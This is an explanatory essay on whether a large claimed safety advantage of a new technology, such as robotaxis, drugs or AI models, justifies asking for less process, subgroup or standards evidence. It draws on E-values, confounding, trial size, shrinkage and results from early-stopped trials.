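# How the size of a claimed safety improvement should change what other evidence is required

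## What is being compared, and which other evidence is at stake

Companies that want to introduce a new drug, a driverless car or an AI model often argue that it is safer than what people rely on now. Regulators have usually also asked how the company developed it, whether some groups fare worse under it, and whether it meets technical and legal standards. Engineers, lawyers, doctors and policy researchers disagree about whether a large enough safety improvement makes some of this other evidence unnecessary, and about how much more of it a small improvement requires.

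Suppose that, over some fixed amount of use, existing practice would leave 100 people seriously injured. The developer of one new system says it would injure only 20, an 80% cut. The developer of another says its system would injure 90, a 10% cut. Whether a regulator should require much less further evidence for the first system than for the second depends partly on what the percentages represent and partly on what the further evidence is for.

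### The comparison itself

So far both percentages are *claimed advantages*, improvements over existing practice that a developer asserts and nobody has checked. An improvement becomes a *measured advantage* once someone has estimated it from data, even if that person works for the developer. In May 2026, for example, a group of clinicians published an open letter in favour of driverless cars, which Axios covered in *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The clinicians relied on a peer-reviewed study, written by employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, of 56.7 million driverless miles by the company's cars. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had on the same streets. The 85% is a measured advantage because it comes from counts of real crashes, but a regulator might reasonably want to know more about how the employees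 did the counting.

The other side of the comparison is the *status quo baseline*, such as human drivers, the standard drug or an earlier AI model. A fair baseline is hard to choose. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, reports that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest type of road (the Turnpike) and the most dangerous. A fivefold difference is an 80% reduction, so a car that drives no better than a person could appear to match the 80% system if it kept to the safest roads and its developer took the baseline from the most dangerous ones. Careful analysts correct for road type, weather, vehicle age and drunk drivers. Any such difference they miss is a *hidden bias*, which can produce some or all of a measured advantage.

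The usual measure for this comparison is the *rate ratio*, the harm rate under the new system divided by the baseline rate. The 80% system has a rate ratio of 0.2, and the 10% system has a rate ratio of 0.9. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the new system does more harm.

Injury counts also vary by chance, so statisticians report a *confidence interval* around the ratio, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. (Strictly, a 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) Suppose each imaginary system goes through a trial long enough for existing practice to produce 100 injuries, and the trials find 20 and 90. If the baseline is known perfectly and only chance affects the counts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.31 for the 80% system, and from about 0.72 to 1.11 for the 10% system. The second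 range includes 1, so the 10% system could be no improvement, or slightly worse. The interval doesn't account for a badly chosen baseline, which shifts the whole range however long the trial runs.

### Positive risk balance

In the debate over automated vehicles, the comparison is called *positive risk balance*. It originated with a German commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry figures, which the transport minister appointed in 2016 under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules, and wrote in rule 2 that licensing automated systems is "not justifiable unless" it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

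That wording sets a minimum. A system that fails the test should get no licence, but the commission did not write that every system that passes should get one. The same rule puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations". Elsewhere the commission asked for official licensing and monitoring, for designs that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and for a ban on offsetting victims against one another when a crash is unavoidable. Some later accounts are less precise. The Australian transport research centre iMOVE lists among the report's key findings that automated driving is "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. In rule 6, the commission wrote only that introducing such systems "may be" socially and ethically mandated.

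People now mostly use the term for a slightly weaker condition than the German one, namely that an automated vehicle cause no more harm overall than comparable human driving. The size of the advantage does not matter in either version. Rate ratios of 0.2 and 0.9 both pass if they are true, so any reason to treat the two hypothetical systems differently has to come from outside the condition.

### Three other kinds of evidence

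Counts of harm, in trials or in use, are *outcome evidence*. The dispute is over what a regulator should ask for besides.

*Process evidence* concerns how people designed, tested, changed and managed a system, rather than what happened in use. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because testing destroys them. Confidence in the other 1,999,900 has to come from process evidence that the equipment was calibrated, the staff trained and the procedures reliable. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn against training a car's software on the data meant for validating its safety, since a good result on that data would then prove little. Only the development records would reveal the mistake. Companies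 that sign the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, agree to describe to regulators how they developed a model, including the training method and data.

A *subgroup analysis* tests whether an effect holds for particular groups of people or under particular conditions. For a drug, the group might be patients whose kidneys clear it slowly. For an AI model that refuses dangerous requests in English, the test might be to make the same requests in Amharic. For cars, the obvious group is people outside them. Koopman and Widen quote the transport researcher Noah Goodall on a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which Goodall thought might be unacceptable despite the net 900 lives saved. Such a shift, in which harm to one identifiable group rises while total harm falls, is a *risk transfer*.

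*Standards conformance* means demonstrated compliance with an agreed technical standard or a legal safety rule. US drug makers must follow the rules on good manufacturing practice. Carmakers in the US must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, a set of tests for particular features, and may choose to follow ISO 26262, an international standard on hazards from malfunctioning vehicle systems. Signatories of the EU code report how far their security measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as published advice on protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

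These kinds of evidence overlap. Good manufacturing practice, for example, is a standard for a process. *Safe Enough* (Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar, Best and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation report on automated vehicles, similarly sorts evidence into measurements, processes and thresholds, and also examines how to combine them. Because the kinds overlap, a regulator can't decide whether it can do without a document just by classing it as "process evidence", and it helps more to ask what the document is for.

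### What the other evidence is for

Some of the other evidence supports the advantage figure. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical case that resembles the 10% system. A fleet of automated vehicles has a 10% lower death rate than human drivers, after adjustment for road conditions and type of driver. But every automated vehicle has automatic emergency braking, most of the older cars in the comparison lack it, and the braking accounts for the entire improvement. The computer driver is more dangerous than a person driving the same car, so these cars would save more lives with human drivers. The 10% is a real advantage over the old fleet, but it is not evidence that the computer drives well. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall that makes this case more plausible. In it, early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, after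 adjustment.

The size of the advantage plausibly matters for this purpose, because a large advantage leaves more room for error before the new system is no better than the old one. Koopman and Widen, who object to relying on a single net figure, allow that a margin of "an order of magnitude or more" could let analysts neglect minor factors. But that margin requires a rate ratio of 0.1 or less, which even the 80% system does not achieve.

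Other evidence covers harms that the figure leaves out. A trial that counts heart attacks can miss liver damage, and a crash rate misses the trouble robotaxis have caused without crashing. Koopman and Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), report that the San Francisco fire department counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody definitively traced an injury to any of them, but a delayed fire engine is plainly a safety matter, and an 80% lower crash rate doesn't show how often such delays happen. The size of the advantage does indicate how bad the uncounted harm would have to be to cancel it. That would take the equivalent of 80 further serious injuries for the 80% system, and only 10 for the other system. A regulator still needs some evidence about the uncounted harm to know whether it comes near either number.

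Some evidence shows that a developer has met duties it owes however large the safety improvement is. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Courts judge the particular act, and US vehicle regulators have worked in much the same way. They pursue breaches of a standard and specific dangerous defects, and have not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on harm. One recall concerned a driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, which is illegal however few people it hurts. Drug law is even stricter on paper. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the tablets, and the FDA can go to court without direct evidence of a defect.

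If a duty applies regardless of the size of a safety improvement, an 80% improvement does no more to fulfill it than a 10% improvement. Officials can still consider benefits when deciding how to respond to a breach of that duty. For example, the FDA usually advises patients already taking a drug affected by such a breach to continue, because stopping treatment could hurt them more than continuing it.

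So the answer may differ for a single document depending on its purpose. A log of software changes can support the figure by showing that the crash record belongs to the version now on the road. A standard may also require the developer to keep that log. A large advantage might justify accepting gaps in the log for one of these purposes but not the other.

### The main positions

One view is that a large enough safety advantage is sufficient reason to release a system, because any further requirement that delays it leads to deaths. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes a similar case for robotaxis as a public health measure. An early version of the argument required only a small advantage. In research described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that releasing cars only 10% safer than the average human driver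 would save more lives over the long run than waiting for nearly perfect ones. They assumed the 10% was known, however, and Kalra asked how anyone could establish a car's level of safety before it was in wide use. She also thought the right moment for release probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

The opposing view treats each requirement as a separate threshold, so exceeding one doesn't make up for missing another. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines US road deaths falling from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every one of the dead a child hit in a marked crosswalk by a speeding robotaxi that had run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome despite the 75% cut in deaths, which is close to that of the better of the two imaginary systems. For him, lower net harm is only one constraint, as it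 was one of six criteria in the earlier work with Widen, and a system that misses any constraint is unacceptable.

A middle view is that the demand for evidence should vary with the size of the advantage, but only for some kinds of evidence. The EU code comes close to this. A company that shows its model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model need not send regulators the routine six-monthly update of its safety report. It can also do without the outside evaluators that other models normally need under the rule, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The general duties to keep records and report serious incidents, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, have no such exception. The code differs from the middle view in one respect, because a model that only matches the reference model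 gets the same relief as a far safer one.

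## How much measurement error an advantage can absorb

A large advantage needs less evidence behind it mainly because few mistakes are big enough to account for it. Suppose the developer of the 80% system counted 20 injuries. If the system were really no safer than existing practice, it would have injured 100 people, and the developer would have missed 80 of them. The developer of the 10% system, who counted 90, would have missed only 10, which could happen through slightly careless record-keeping.

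A larger advantage can also absorb more hidden bias. Epidemiologists made this argument in the 1950s in a dispute about cigarettes, and statisticians have since turned it into a formula that anyone can apply to a published rate ratio.

### Cornfield and the smoking gene

No ethical trial could assign people to smoke, so the evidence on smoking and lung cancer came from people who had chosen to. One study that began in 1959 matched 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with men who had never smoked regularly but were similar in age, education, drinking habits, medical history and many other characteristics. The smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) recounts the statistician R. A. Fisher's objection to earlier findings of this kind, which was that a gene might both make people want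 to smoke and give them lung cancer, in which case the cigarettes themselves could be harmless.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by working out how common such a gene would have to be. If smoking does nothing and only people with the gene ever get lung cancer, which is the case most favorable to Fisher's theory, each group's death rate from the disease depends only on what share of its members carry the gene. If smokers die of lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, the gene must then be nine times as common among smokers. If people without the gene sometimes get lung cancer too, the imbalance must be even greater. This rules out any gene that more than one in nine non-smokers carry, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it. Cornfield's group wrote of a rarer one that "no such agent has been found or suggested", in a passage that *Semiparametric sensitivity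 analysis* (2021) reprints.

Fisher turned out to be partly right. In 2012 researchers found that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, directly, lung cancer. But among people who smoked the same amount, those with two copies of a variant had only about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variant would produce a ratio of only about 1.7, which could easily account for an observed ratio of 1.1 but falls far short of nine.

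Cornfield had other evidence besides the size of the ratio. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, points out that the 1959 article also covered animal experiments, population trends and the much higher ratio, about 60, for heavy smokers. One critic had suggested that the studies happened to start with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the gap between the groups should have narrowed over the years, but it widened. The ninefold ratio was mainly useful as evidence against the hidden gene explanation.

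### The E-value

A hidden factor can only distort a comparison if it is more common in one group than the other and also changes the risk of harm. Statisticians call such a factor a *confounder*. Cornfield's argument deals with the first of these two links on its own. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a limit that takes both into account. If the confounder is *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk by *b*, then the most it can change the rate ratio by is a factor of

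B = ab / (a + b − 1).

A confounder that is twice as common in one group and doubles the risk can change the rate ratio by a factor of at most 4/3. For the system with a measured 80% reduction in harm, a bias that large would raise the ratio from 0.2 to about 0.27, which is still a 73% reduction. For the system with a measured 10% reduction, it would raise the ratio from 0.9 to 1.2, so a system that looked slightly safer could be causing 20% more harm than existing practice.

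It is also possible to work backwards and ask for the weakest confounder that could explain an advantage completely. Let R be the inverse of the rate ratio, which is 5 for the 80% system and about 1.11 for the 10% system. Then make both links equally strong, call that strength E, and set B equal to R. This gives E² = R(2E − 1), and the solution is

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) named this the *E-value* in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It is about 9.5 for the 80% system and about 1.5 for the 10% system. A single hidden factor could therefore explain the whole 80% only if it were about 9.5 times as common in one group and also multiplied the risk of injury by about 9.5, though one link could be weaker if the other were stronger. VanderWeele and Ding note that even twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical and social research,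 and that a factor with effects that large on both links would be rarer still. In one of their examples, on breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, they considered a strength of 1.4 on both links quite plausible.

An advantage can also shrink substantially without disappearing. If a regulator needs to know whether the 80% system at least halves injuries, a confounder with a strength of about 4.4 on both links could mean that it doesn't.

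To account for chance, VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating a second E-value from whichever end of the confidence interval is nearer to no effect. In the imaginary trials, the interval for the 80% system ended at 0.31, which gives an E-value of about 5.9. The interval for the 10% system included 1, so its second E-value is 1, meaning that no hidden bias is needed to explain the result. Real findings are often closer to the 10% system's. In *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* (2026), which pools studies of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, patients on the drugs had a 15% lower rate of serious liver disease. The E-value is 1.63 for the estimate and about 1.16 for the end of the interval nearer to no effect.

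Zhang and Small describe an observational study in which pregnant women with a moderate caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of having a baby with low birth weight, though the interval around that estimate went down to 1.1. A randomised trial later switched some pregnant coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee and found no effect on birth weight.

### Objections to the number

Critics complain that the E-value is just the rate ratio in another form and contains no information about which confounders exist. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, showed how misleading it can be, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They looked at whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to get a psychiatric diagnosis, and treated 14 recorded characteristics, such as age and cancer type, as the only confounders. The risk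 ratio was 1.15 after adjusting for all 14 and 1.24 without adjustment, a bias of only about 7%. Yet the strengths of the two links, calculated for the 14 characteristics together, were about 10 and 261, far above the E-value of 1.79. These strengths come from the most extreme combinations of characteristics, which can have little influence on the average.

A low E-value can therefore overstate the threat from hidden factors, which may easily exceed it and still barely change the estimate, while a high one can understate the threat, because associations that seem implausibly strong do occur in ordinary data. This seems a good reason not to treat 9.5 as proof of anything. These limits matter less for the comparison between the two systems. A bias as small as the Swedish one would reduce the 10% system's advantage to 3%, but the 80% system's only to 78%.

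Several modest confounders can also add up. Six of them could together explain the full 80% if each were twice as common in one group and doubled the risk, provided they were independent and all biased the result in the same direction. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) acknowledge in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* that when there are several unmeasured confounders, even a large E-value may provide little evidence of a real effect. They think the method works best when the data have one known gap, or when researchers have corrected for every confounder they know about and are worried about an unknown one.

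Even a fourfold advantage can come from a biased comparison. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin C patients survived for about 210 days on average and the others for about 50, but randomised trials later found no benefit. Zhang and Small explain that the comparison did not account for the stage of the disease or where it had spread, and that doctors seem to have declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness.

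Zhang and Small contrast this with a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. Among them, 31% reported a persistent low mood, compared with 10% of similar people without such a loss, and the lower end of the interval for the difference was 6 percentage points. They still find the result fairly convincing, because the study included only crashes in which the driver was not at fault, and being hit by someone else is close to random. How large an advantage is depends on the biases that the study's design allows. Even when the ratio is large, a regulator has to know how the developer chose the comparison group to judge those biases.

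There is some evidence that researchers use the E-value to avoid this work. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed papers that reported E-values and found that researchers rarely concluded that confounding threatened their results. E-values were similar in papers where researchers acknowledged this threat and papers where they didn't. VanderWeele and Mathur observe that at least a quarter of the studies whose researchers thought confounding unlikely to matter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval.

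### Choosing the human driver

Driving is a good test case because the size of one important confounder, road type, is known. Koopman and Widen reported a fivefold spread between Pennsylvania road types. That could explain the 80% system's whole advantage, but only if the developer compared the system's record on the safest roads with a baseline from the most dangerous ones.

Driving only on safer roads would not necessarily account for an 80% advantage. Suppose there are two kinds of road, one with five times the death rate per mile of the other, and people drive half their miles on each. An automated car that drove exactly as well as a person but stayed on the safer roads would have a third of the average human death rate, so it would appear to have a 67% advantage. If the car showed an 80% advantage over the human average instead, its death rate would still be 40% lower than that of human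 drivers on the same roads.

The 10% system has no such protection. A car that drives exactly as well as a person would appear 10% safer if it did 42.5% of its miles on the dangerous roads instead of half. A fleet operator might easily create an imbalance that size without noticing, for example by keeping cars closer to the depot on busy evenings.

Roads are only part of the baseline. Koopman and Widen also list the weather, the light, the vehicle's age and weight, the driver's age and experience, and who the victims are. They imagine a developer comparing a new automated car, which has excellent safety equipment and drives on empty city streets in fine weather, with the statistically average driver. That driver has a 12-year-old car with fewer safety features, sometimes drives through snow or at dusk on dangerous secondary roads, and is occasionally drunk. In the simplified example, roads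 alone could account for a threefold difference, so the other factors together would need to add only a 1.7-fold difference to explain the whole 80%. A large advantage can therefore absorb the small errors left after a careful correction, but it can't make up for having no correction.

Some of these choices are more about values than accuracy. Koopman and Widen note that policymakers might leave drunk drivers out of the baseline because they want automated cars to match a sober person. If that lowered the baseline death rate by a tenth, the 10% advantage would disappear and the 80% advantage would become 78%. People who disagree about which baseline to use can still agree that the 80% system is safer than human drivers, but whether the 10% system is safer depends on the baseline they choose.

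In *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (2023), a book excerpt, Koopman uses this kind of reasoning to argue for a much larger advantage. Koopman borrows the safety factor from mechanical engineering, where a designer makes a beam stronger than it needs to be. Koopman tells developers with a factor of 10 "not to sweat the small stuff", such as the age of the drivers in the baseline or the postcodes where the cars operate. On the simplified roads, a tenfold advantage would leave the cars at least twice as safe as people even if the comparison were as unfair as possible.

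The factor of 100 is a design target. Koopman expects that optimistic predictions and changes in driving conditions could easily use up a factor of 10, leaving a car that its developer believed to be 100 times safer only 10 times safer in practice. Koopman also wants room for bad publicity, lawsuits and the public's inflated opinion of its own driving, none of which is measurement error. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this target may require a car to be far safer than human drivers just so that its developer can skip some of the analysis, when a car with a smaller safety advantage and a careful baseline would have met the same test.

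### How many miles

A small advantage takes far longer to detect than a large one, even if everyone knows the baseline rate exactly. For example, a regulator might want to be 95% confident that the new system is better than the baseline, and the developer might want an 80% chance of passing if the claimed advantage is true.

For the 80% system, the trial only needs to run until existing practice would have produced about 7 deaths. A system no better than existing practice would have only about a 3% chance of causing two or fewer deaths in that period, so a count of two or fewer is good evidence of an improvement. The 80% system would cause 1.4 deaths on average and would have about an 83% chance of staying at or below two.

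The system with a 10% advantage needs a trial long enough that existing practice would produce about 600 deaths. Counts of that size typically vary by about 24 in either direction by chance, so the regulator would want to see fewer than about 560. The system would cause 540 on average and would pass four times out of five. A trial half as long would reduce the expected gap from 60 deaths to 30 but the chance variation only from 24 to 17, so the system would fail much more often.

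The US has about one road death per 74 million miles, according to the figures Koopman and Widen use. The table converts the required number of deaths into miles and adds two other rate ratios for comparison.

| Rate ratio | E-value | Deaths expected at the baseline rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | about 600 | 44 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | about 20 | 1.5 billion |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | about 7 | 520 million |
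| 0.1 | 19.5 | about 5 | 370 million |

Showing that cars halve the death rate takes about a thirtieth of the miles needed to show a 10% improvement, but going from an 80% cut to a 90% cut reduces the miles needed by relatively little. The E-value doubles over that last step, so a very large advantage helps mainly by making the result more resistant to bias.

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) made calculations of this sort famous. According to its abstract, self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety, which would take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Kalra repeated the point in a RAND commentary, *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016). *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reprints the abstract.

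That was a reasonable conclusion about small test fleets. When Koopman and Widen wrote, they estimated that each robotaxi company had driven perhaps one to three million miles. The Waymo study that the clinicians later relied on covered 56.7 million. Proving an 80% cut in deaths would take about nine times the study's mileage, which is realistic for a commercial fleet, but proving a 10% cut would take nearly 800 times. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner, but Koopman and Widen question how well milder crashes predict deaths.

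The short trial is more sensitive to several deaths in a single incident. These calculations treat deaths as independent events, but Koopman and Widen warn that cars with the same software may not fail independently. A faulty update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of them at once. Three deaths in one such incident would make the 80% system fail its test, but would barely change a total of 540 deaths. If no such incident happens during the trial, the system passes, but the trial is too short to give a reliable estimate of how often one might occur.

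Extra miles also do nothing about hidden bias. After 44 billion miles, the developer of the 10% system could show that its cars had fewer deaths than the baseline, but the E-value would still be about 1.5 for the estimate and 1.2 for the end of the interval. VanderWeele and Ding stress that even a very large sample cannot raise the E-value beyond what the effect size allows. So the developer needs both more data and a better comparison.

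### Medical rules for large effects

Many panels that draft medical treatment guidelines apply a version of this argument through GRADE, a method for rating confidence in evidence. They normally start observational studies at "low", but can raise the rating by one level if the treatment at least halves or doubles the risk, and by two levels if it cuts the risk to less than a fifth or raises it more than fivefold. Serious flaws in the studies can block the increase. The 80% system is exactly at the threshold for two levels, and the 10% system would get no increase.

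Fixed thresholds don't account for which confounders are likely in a given field. *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* describes a preliminary 2021 proposal from the group behind GRADE to compare the E-value with the strength of a "reference confounder" that researchers have measured. Road type could be the reference confounder for automated cars. The fivefold difference between road types is well below the 80% system's E-value of 9.5 but far above the 10% system's 1.5.

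Drug regulators are stricter. ICH E10, a 2000 international guideline on clinical trials, covers studies that compare treated patients with people outside the trial, such as patients from old records. It limits such comparisons to cases where the effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable, and it calls for objective outcomes and a good understanding of what else influences them. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with human crash statistics has the same design. Death is an objective outcome and an 80% cut is arguably dramatic, but the human death rate varies fivefold with the type of road, so it is hardly predictable until someone has corrected for such differences.

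In a 2007 *BMJ* article on when randomised trials are unnecessary, Paul Glasziou and colleagues suggested that rate ratios beyond 10 are very likely to reflect real treatment effects, even if confounding has exaggerated them. One of their examples is the "mother's kiss", in which a parent blows into a child's mouth to dislodge an object stuck in the nose. The object comes out within seconds, so there is very little else that could have moved it. Crash rates, by contrast, also change with the roads, the weather and the age of the cars, and the 80% system's advantage is a rate ratio of only 5.

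## When a large claimed advantage is itself doubtful

Suppose one developer's cars injure 2 people while human drivers, covering the same distance on the same roads, injure 10. Another developer's cars injure 120 people while human drivers injure 600. Both developers can claim an 80% reduction, with an E-value of about 9.5. But the first claim is based on so few injuries that chance could have produced much of the reduction. A regulator who asked the first developer for less evidence because 80% is a large reduction would be relying on a figure that more data would probably lower.

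### Shrinking an estimate

Statisticians allow for this through *shrinkage*. They combine an estimate with what is already known about similar cases, giving less weight to less precise estimates. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, so that no effect is zero and halving and doubling the harm are equally far from it. For a rate ratio of 0.2, the logarithm is about −1.61.

The calculation needs two more numbers. One is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For the logarithm of a ratio of two counts, it is roughly the square root of 1/*a* + 1/*b*, which is just under 0.8 for 2 and 10 injuries and 0.1 for 120 and 600. The other is the standard deviation of the *prior*, the range of true effects that someone would expect before seeing the data. If the prior for the logarithm of the ratio is a normal distribution centred on no effect,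 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 95% of true ratios would lie between 0.56 and 1.8, so most new systems would be at most moderately better or worse than the old ones.

The best estimate of the true log ratio is then the observed one multiplied by

w = 0.3² / (0.3² + s²),

where *s* is the standard error. If *s* is 0.8, *w* is about 0.12, and −1.61 shrinks to −0.20, a rate ratio of about 0.82. If *s* is 0.1, *w* is 0.9 and the ratio is still about 0.23. The first developer's 80% reduction has become 18%, and the second's has become 77%. (The formula is rough for very small counts. A calculation from the 2 and 10 injuries themselves gives about 0.75.)

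The first developer's result depends heavily on the prior. Bartoš, Otte and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses of binary and time to event outcomes*, fitted a prior to nearly 12,000 pooled analyses of medical trials. For risk ratios, their prior is centred on no effect with a scale of 0.32, close to the 0.3 used here, but extreme effects are much more likely than under the normal prior. The chance of a true ratio of 0.2 or lower is about 1 in 130 under their prior and about 1 in 24 million under the normal one. With their prior, the first developer's ratio shrinks only to about 0.66, and the second's stays at 0.20.

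Medical experience may also be a poor guide to cars. Even within medicine, Bartoš and colleagues found that the prior for oral health was as much as six times wider than the one for heart disease. A developer with good evidence about why its system should prevent most crashes could reasonably argue for a wider prior. With a standard deviation of 1, the first developer's ratio would be about 0.37. Other evidence about the system therefore matters a great deal when there are few injuries, but the choice of prior makes little difference when there are hundreds.

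### Why small studies report large advantages

The formula removes the same share of the log effect from every estimate with the same standard error, whatever its size. But large estimates deserve particular suspicion because of how they come to public attention. With a standard error of 0.8, a reduction is statistically significant (by the usual test, that the 95% interval excludes 1) only if the estimated ratio is below about 0.21. If the true ratio is 0.8, a 20% reduction, about one such study in 20 would find a significant benefit, and every one of those would report a reduction of at least 79%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

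van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimated how common this is, using 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of reviews of medical treatments. They took the spread of the trials' results and removed the part that chance alone would add, which left the spread of the true effects. The median trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its true effect, although researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%.

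They then sorted the trials by P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment did nothing. The first developer's P value, about 0.04, falls between 0.01 and 0.05. Among trials in that range, half exaggerated the effect by at least 56% and a quarter by at least 181%, though 95% got its direction right. Among trials with P values below 0.001, the median exaggeration was only 16%.

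If the first developer had exaggerated the log effect by 56%, the true ratio would be about 0.36. That is much better than 0.82 because van Zwet and colleagues grouped trials by P value alone, so their group includes large trials with modest effects. The normal prior also reduces the developer's estimated benefit because an 80% reduction is rare.

Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, studied what happens to very large effects when other researchers run more trials. They searched 85,002 comparisons from 3,082 Cochrane reviews for trials with a statistically significant odds ratio of 5 or more. (When the outcome is rare, this is about as large as a rate ratio of 0.2, in the opposite direction.) In 9.7% of the comparisons the first published trial had an effect that large, and in another 6.1% only a later trial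 did. These trials were small, with a median of 18 events in the first trials and 15 in the later ones. But *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports a median of only 14 events in trials on the other topics, so a trial's small size alone does not identify an exaggerated result.

Pooling with other trials shrank 90% of the very large effects from first trials and 98% of those from later trials. The median odds ratio fell from about 12 to 4 for first trials and from 10 to 2.6 for later ones. Those odds ratios are still substantial, so most of the treatments probably had some effect. In a sample of 500 topics, 46 kept a very large effect with strong statistical support, but none of these concerned mortality. Across the whole database, Pereira and colleagues found only one treatment with a large, well-supported reduction in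 deaths, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure.

An effect as large as an 80% cut in road deaths would have almost no precedent in medicine. Driving may be different, because a new drug usually adds a little to existing care, while an automated car replaces the drunk or tired driver entirely. That is a fair argument for a wider prior, but a developer would have to support it with evidence about how the car drives.

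In *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues (2016) asked whether a very large effect (a ratio of 0.2 or less, or 5 or more) could show that further trials were unnecessary. When the first trial also had a P value below 0.001, a later large trial found a significant effect in the same direction in 19 of 21 cases. Nagendran and colleagues still advised against such a rule, partly because researchers had so rarely followed up a very large effect with a large trial.

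### Trials that stop early

The timing of a trial's end can also exaggerate its results. A monitoring committee often checks the results while a trial is running, so that patients don't get the worse treatment for longer than necessary. Each check is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance. A committee that checks five times using the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference between two identical treatments.

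*Stopping boundaries* are stricter thresholds that bring this chance back to 5%. With five looks, the Pocock rule requires a result about 2.4 standard errors from no effect at every look, compared with 1.96 for a single test. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires about 4.6 at the first look, falling to about 2.0 at the last. The table shows the highest rate ratio at which the committee could declare a benefit under each rule, in an imaginary trial with two equal groups and a look after every 40 injuries.

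| Injuries so far | O'Brien–Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 120 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 160 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Suppose the true ratio is 0.7. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the trial can stop at 80 injuries only if chance has pushed the estimate down to 0.45 or lower. If chance had pushed it up instead, the trial would have continued, and later injuries would probably have brought the estimate back towards 0.7. The rule limits how often a useless treatment appears to work, but it doesn't correct the estimate when a trial stops early because chance exaggerated the benefit.

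*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, on the same 63 medical questions. Clinicians who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. On average, the risk ratio in the stopped trials was 0.71 times the ratio in the others. So if the other trials found a ratio of 0.8, a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically report about 0.57, a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

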